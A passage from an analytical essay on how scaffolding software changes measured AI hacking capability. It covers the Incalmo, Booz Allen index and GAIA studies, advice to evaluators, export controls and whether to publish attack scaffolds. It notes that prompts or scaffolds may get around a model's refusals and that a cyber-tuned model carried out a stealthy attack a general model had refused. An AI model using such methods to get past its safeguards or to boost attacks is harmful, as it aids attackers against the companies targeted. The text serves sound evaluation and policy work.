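That would be a striking case of a bare-shell test understating a model, but the meaning of "rivalled" is unclear because Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the scaffold, no number of attempts and no description of the software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* calls the result "a gap of 67 points closed by plumbing", which goes beyond what the firm reported.

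The comparison was probably about intrusion alone, because Booz Allen says elsewhere that simple supporting software helped weaker models that had stalled just short of taking over the network. If the scaffold raised Sonnet 5's intrusion score to Mythos's 86 but left its flaw-finding score at 0, its index would be 43, enough for fourth place but only about half of Mythos's 80.

The firm also has a commercial interest in the finding. In the press release for the report, Booz Allen (2026) introduced Guile, a product meant to disrupt AI attackers, and wrote, "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." If ordinary models become dangerous with the right scaffold, more customers need such a product. The Sonnet result may still be true, but it is much weaker evidence than the Incalmo tests, for which Singer and colleagues published the results and the code.

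Booz Allen later reissued the report with an addendum on newer models and revised rankings. By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. The firm still tests the models without scaffolds, so the rankings still have the weakness it warned about in its report.

Other comparisons suggest that the effect of a scaffold depends heavily on which scaffolds are compared. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a test of whether models can establish lasting access to computers they attack, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 completed 64 of 203 tasks with a basic scaffold and 66 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing the model made a larger difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol completing 86 tasks with the basic scaffold. Both scaffolds are general-purpose, however, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a scaffold adds expertise in hacking,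 as Incalmo does.

### A small model and a pipeline that did its work

A useful experiment on the opposite error used a model small enough to run on a laptop. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine security flaws in it, along with harmless code that looked suspicious. They then built a pipeline around the model, which has 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

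In the first stage, several copies of the model examined the code in different roles, while ordinary software searched for patterns typical of security flaws. In the second, the pipeline fed the program unusual inputs, many of them handmade, and a standard tool checked for memory errors. The whole pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

The researchers next removed the pattern search, the handmade inputs and a step that corrected the labels for each type of flaw. Without them, the model produced no inputs that triggered a flaw, scoring 0 out of 9 by crash verification. It pointed to two of the flawed lines but named the right type of flaw for only one. Some of the inputs it proposed were placeholder text.

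Comparing 9 with 0 slightly exaggerates the difference. One of the planted flaws is a password written into the code, which wouldn't make the program crash, so a count of crashes could never have reached 9. The fairer comparison is 9 with 2, still a very large gap for the same model and program.

Riegler and colleagues also traced which part of the pipeline had found each flaw. They credited the model with only one of the nine, which another component had also found. Pattern matching and handmade inputs found seven. From the headline score alone, readers would have credited a tiny model with the work of conventional security software. The Incalmo results carry a milder version of this risk, since Perry's script had completed similar networks without a language model.

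The perfect score is weak evidence of how the pipeline would do on other software, because the researchers had refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws. They also didn't test a larger model, so they can't say whether a better one would have succeeded without the pipeline. Scoring errors can also produce a perfect score, as happened when an early version of their scoring code read the names of the flaws from comments in the program.

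### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

If better models need less help, testing them from a bare shell should become more reliable over time. Sonnet 4.5's successes without Incalmo suggest that this may be happening. The most careful comparison of scaffolds across stronger and weaker models, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), examines the idea directly, though with general-assistant questions instead of cyber tasks. The questions require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

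Starace ran five models on 139 questions and planned three attempts per question with each of three scaffolds. One was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the answer. The last had the model write a complete plan before acting. Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

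The table gives accuracy differences in percentage points. It leaves out attempts that ended because of a technical fault in Anthropic's service. The last column, calculated from Starace's published counts, compares only the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools.

| Model | Easier questions, best minus worst scaffold | Harder questions, best minus worst scaffold | Harder questions, planning scaffolds only |
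|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

On the easier questions, the prediction held among the Claude models. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7 was the model most sensitive to the scaffold. It answered 56% correctly in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace therefore rejected the prediction and concluded that the effect of scaffolds is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

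The last column weakens that conclusion. The simple loop gave models a web browser, while the planning scaffolds gave them a search tool and a text editor. When the tools were the same, the scaffold mattered a great deal for Haiku, the weakest model, and hardly at all for Opus. Much of the Opus gap may therefore come from the tools. This matters less for judging risk than for explaining the gap, because an attacker can choose the tools as well as the scaffold.

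The size of the Opus gap is also uncertain. It falls from 28 points to 14 if the attempts that ended in a technical fault count as failures. Leaving those attempts out may exaggerate the gap, since the fault seems to have affected longer attempts, which may have involved harder questions.

There is some evidence that strong models still benefit from a good scaffold in security work. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports an Anthropic test in which agents running Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared information found 266. The second group apparently used about four times as many tokens, but that probably explains only part of the twelvefold difference.

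As models improve, they seem to stop needing some kinds of help from a scaffold but still benefit from others. Incalmo's stored exploits matter less to a model that can write its own. Coordination between agents may matter more once each agent is good enough to contribute.

### What an evaluator should do

An evaluator should test each model with a plain shell and again with a strong scaffold, and report both results, because either one alone could mislead readers about the risk. The shell result estimates what someone could do with the model and little engineering. The scaffold result estimates what a well-equipped attacker could do.

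Where possible, the evaluator should also run the scaffold with a simple script in place of the model. If the script does nearly as well as the model, the score is still a good measure of the danger from the whole system but a poor measure of the model. The scaffold should not be developed on the networks used for scoring. Incalmo's tools and the nine-flaw pipeline were both developed that way, which gave them an advantage.

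Evaluators should also describe how they obtained a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the 2 to 4 points between models that papers often treat as meaningful. The description should cover the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit and the cost. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found the cost missing from Booz Allen's results.

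Evaluators should count refusals separately from failed attacks, because combining them would make a model look less capable than it is. In Booz Allen's tests, a general OpenAI model refused a request for a stealthy attack, but a version adapted for cybersecurity carried out the same task. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, and a different prompt or scaffold may get around it.

Even a good assessment can quickly become outdated, including a reassuring one. RAND, an American research organisation, found that people with eight hours and the help of August 2025 chatbots rarely solved its harder hacking challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour with simple prompts, for less than $20 in total. Both the models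 and the way of using them had changed, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Evaluators should also retest old models when scaffolds improve, especially models that anyone can download, because those remain available indefinitely.

No evaluator can know that the best scaffold tried so far is the best one possible. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares several scaffolds on 33 hacking challenges, all using the same model. The best single scaffold solved 15, four scaffolds solved 17 between them, and a system in which different scaffolds exchanged findings solved 19. Some of the increase from 15 to 17 could come from having more attempts, but no single scaffold solved everything that the model could solve.

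Testing is still useful, but this objection limits what an evaluator can conclude from a failure. A success proves that a system can do the task, even if better scaffolds remain undiscovered, while a failure sets only a lower bound on what the model can do, as Riegler and colleagues stress. AISI saw models continue to progress when it raised their token limits. Still, if several teams try different scaffolds and larger token budgets and all get stuck at the same stage, a large hidden ability becomes less likely. The decision to release a model should then include a margin for what those teams missed, so a model that stops one step short of taking over a network shouldn't count as safe.

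### Restricting models or assessing systems

Governments and companies mostly try to control offensive AI by limiting access to particular models. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later. As Anthropic understood it, the order was a response to a technique that amounted to asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws.

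Riegler and colleagues use this case to argue that the government restricted a model because of what a whole system had done, which included a particular prompt and task as well as the model. They propose that whoever builds the scaffold should have to assess the resulting system, because the builder controls what it does and can best foresee it. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and a scaffold builder may be none of these. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and building a scaffold uses no training computation.

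The proposal would improve the figures that governments and buyers rely on, but it would not stop an attack, because criminals who build scaffolds won't file assessments. Riegler and colleagues accept this and apply the duty only to evaluators, companies that integrate models, and others who report or rely on capability figures. They also consider access limits necessary. Model developers would still have to publish their results as lower bounds, describe how they tested, and monitor use where they can.

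Access limits can deny an attacker a model, at least for a while. They also hold back attackers who have no good scaffold, since a weak model alone may be of little use to them. But they work poorly when an attacker can combine a freely available model with a good scaffold. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) points out that no single vendor then controls the model, the hardware and the scaffold. By October 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, had scored 70 for intrusion in Booz Allen's index, where the highest score for an American model was 86. Limits on the leading models delay attackers, but evaluators need to measure complete systems to know for how long.

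### The decision to publish Incalmo

If scaffolds can make existing models more dangerous, publishing one is risky. Singer and colleagues released the code for Incalmo and MHBench but acknowledge that criminals could use it to attack companies. They decided the benefits were greater, including the cheaper testing for defenders that Sekar and Bauer emphasised in their own article. With the code public, other researchers can check the results and build defences against the same methods.

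They also argue that security tools useful for both attack and defense, such as bug-finding programs, have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and that real attackers had already begun using language models. Before publication, they told the leading model vendors about their findings so that the vendors could add safeguards.

The historical argument is plausible but isn't conclusive for software that can conduct most of an attack by itself. A defender who finds a weakness still has to repair it, which can take much longer than exploiting it. Published code also can't be recalled, and it can make every model people already have more capable.

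Telling the vendors made more sense in 2025 than it does now. The researchers had then obtained meaningful results only with closed models, whose vendors could watch for misuse and block it. A vendor can't do that when a capable model runs on an attacker's own computer.

A compromise would have been to publish MHBench and the results but give the task agents only to vetted researchers and defenders. Riegler and colleagues considered restricting access to their own software but decided against it. They argued that vetting would hurt poorly funded defenders most and would make independent testing depend on the institutions whose claims need checking. Well-resourced attackers could build a similar system anyway.

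For Incalmo as it stood in 2025, the case for publication seems stronger. Its few exploits all targeted known flaws, and it had no features for avoiding detection. The same reasoning would not justify releasing a scaffold with a large library of exploits and the ability to hide from defenders.
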